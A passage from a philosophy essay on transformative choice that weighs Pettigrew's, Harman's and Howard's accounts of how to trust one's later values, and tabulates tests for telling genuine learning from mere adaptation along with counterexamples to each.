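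If each self gets an equal weight, police work is worth about 7.3 and Aneri should choose it. Pettigrew applies the same numbers to someone choosing between learning to like an oppressive society and working to make it less oppressive. With equal weights, that person should learn to like the oppression. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are close to one's present ones. He also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values.

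Pettigrew disagrees with Harman about why gladness misleads people. He thinks it involves the wrong comparison. A mother who is glad she had her child judges both motherhood and childlessness by the values she has as a mother. Pettigrew would instead compare how much she values motherhood as a mother with how much she would have valued childlessness if she had remained childless. He would then also take her present values into account.

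He discusses Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. Waiting three months would remove the risk. She would love either child equally, so her later selves' preferences are tied, and her present preference for waiting decides. This gives the right answer for Deborah. But if a fourteen-year-old badly wanted a baby now and her later selves' preferences were also tied, her present preference would decide in favour of having one. Harman's explanation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the girl currently wants.

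Bykvist's and Pettigrew's methods also need a rating of each whole life from the viewpoint of the person leading it, which a values questionnaire doesn't provide. Ruth's simulator can report that benevolence will rank first, but that ranking doesn't show how much a mother would value her life. The simulator would have to produce these ratings, and its makers would have to test them too.

### Telling learning from adaptation

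Ruth has more reason to trust her later values if she has learned something important than if she has only got used to her situation. The arguments above suggest several ways to tell the difference, but there are cases that each gets wrong:

| The change is learning if... | A case this gets wrong |
|---|---|
| She approves of it afterwards | Someone who takes Harman's drug approves of choices that are ruining her life |
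| She is glad of what caused it and would have regretted the alternative | Pettigrew's taste pills, described below |
| Her reasons aren't about attachment to someone | A mother who can say only "because of my daughter" may still have learned how much caring for someone matters |
| It didn't follow a loss of options | A father with no free evenings discovers that he never much enjoyed going out |
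| It lasts after the lost options return | A man released after thirty years in prison still wants other people to plan his day |
| Her new values are close to her old ones | Someone brought up to despise foreigners comes to respect them after working with them |
| Knowing the facts beforehand would have changed her in the same way | A woman who knew the facts about dementia understands their importance only after caring for her father |

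The first test is close to one that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for deciding when governments may "nudge" people towards a choice. They ask whether the people being nudged would themselves approve of the nudge. Paul and Sunstein have since raised the problem that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values (Pettigrew 2022, *Nudging for changing selves*).

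Pettigrew's taste pills are a problem for the second test, which adapts Howard's principle. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less. You can have pill A followed by sorbet, or pill B followed by ice cream. If you chose pill B, you would be glad you weren't eating sorbet, whereas if you chose pill A, you would wish you had ice cream. Judged by gladness and regret, pill B is the better choice, but pill A is obviously better because you would love your dessert. Howard could reply that someone who remembered both pairings of pill and dessert would regret only the dessert, not the choice.

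A simulator could run the test of telling people the facts beforehand. Its makers could give the present Ruth an accurate account of her three years as a mother, without having her live through them, and then ask for her values again. If benevolence moved to the top, information alone might explain the change. If it moved only when the simulated Ruth lived through those years, that wouldn't prove she had merely adapted. Villiger quotes Sobel's remark that people can be vividly aware of the facts and yet "dead to the import" they later find in them.

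Researchers could try the test of restoring lost options on real parents by randomly choosing which of several hundred parents in Miriam's position get their rent paid and a babysitter two nights a week for a year, then comparing the two groups' values. If self-direction became more important only to the parents who got help, lack of money and sleep had probably made it less important to them before. If it didn't, the researchers couldn't tell whether the parents had learned that security matters more or whether, like the released prisoner, they needed longer than a year to get used to having a choice.
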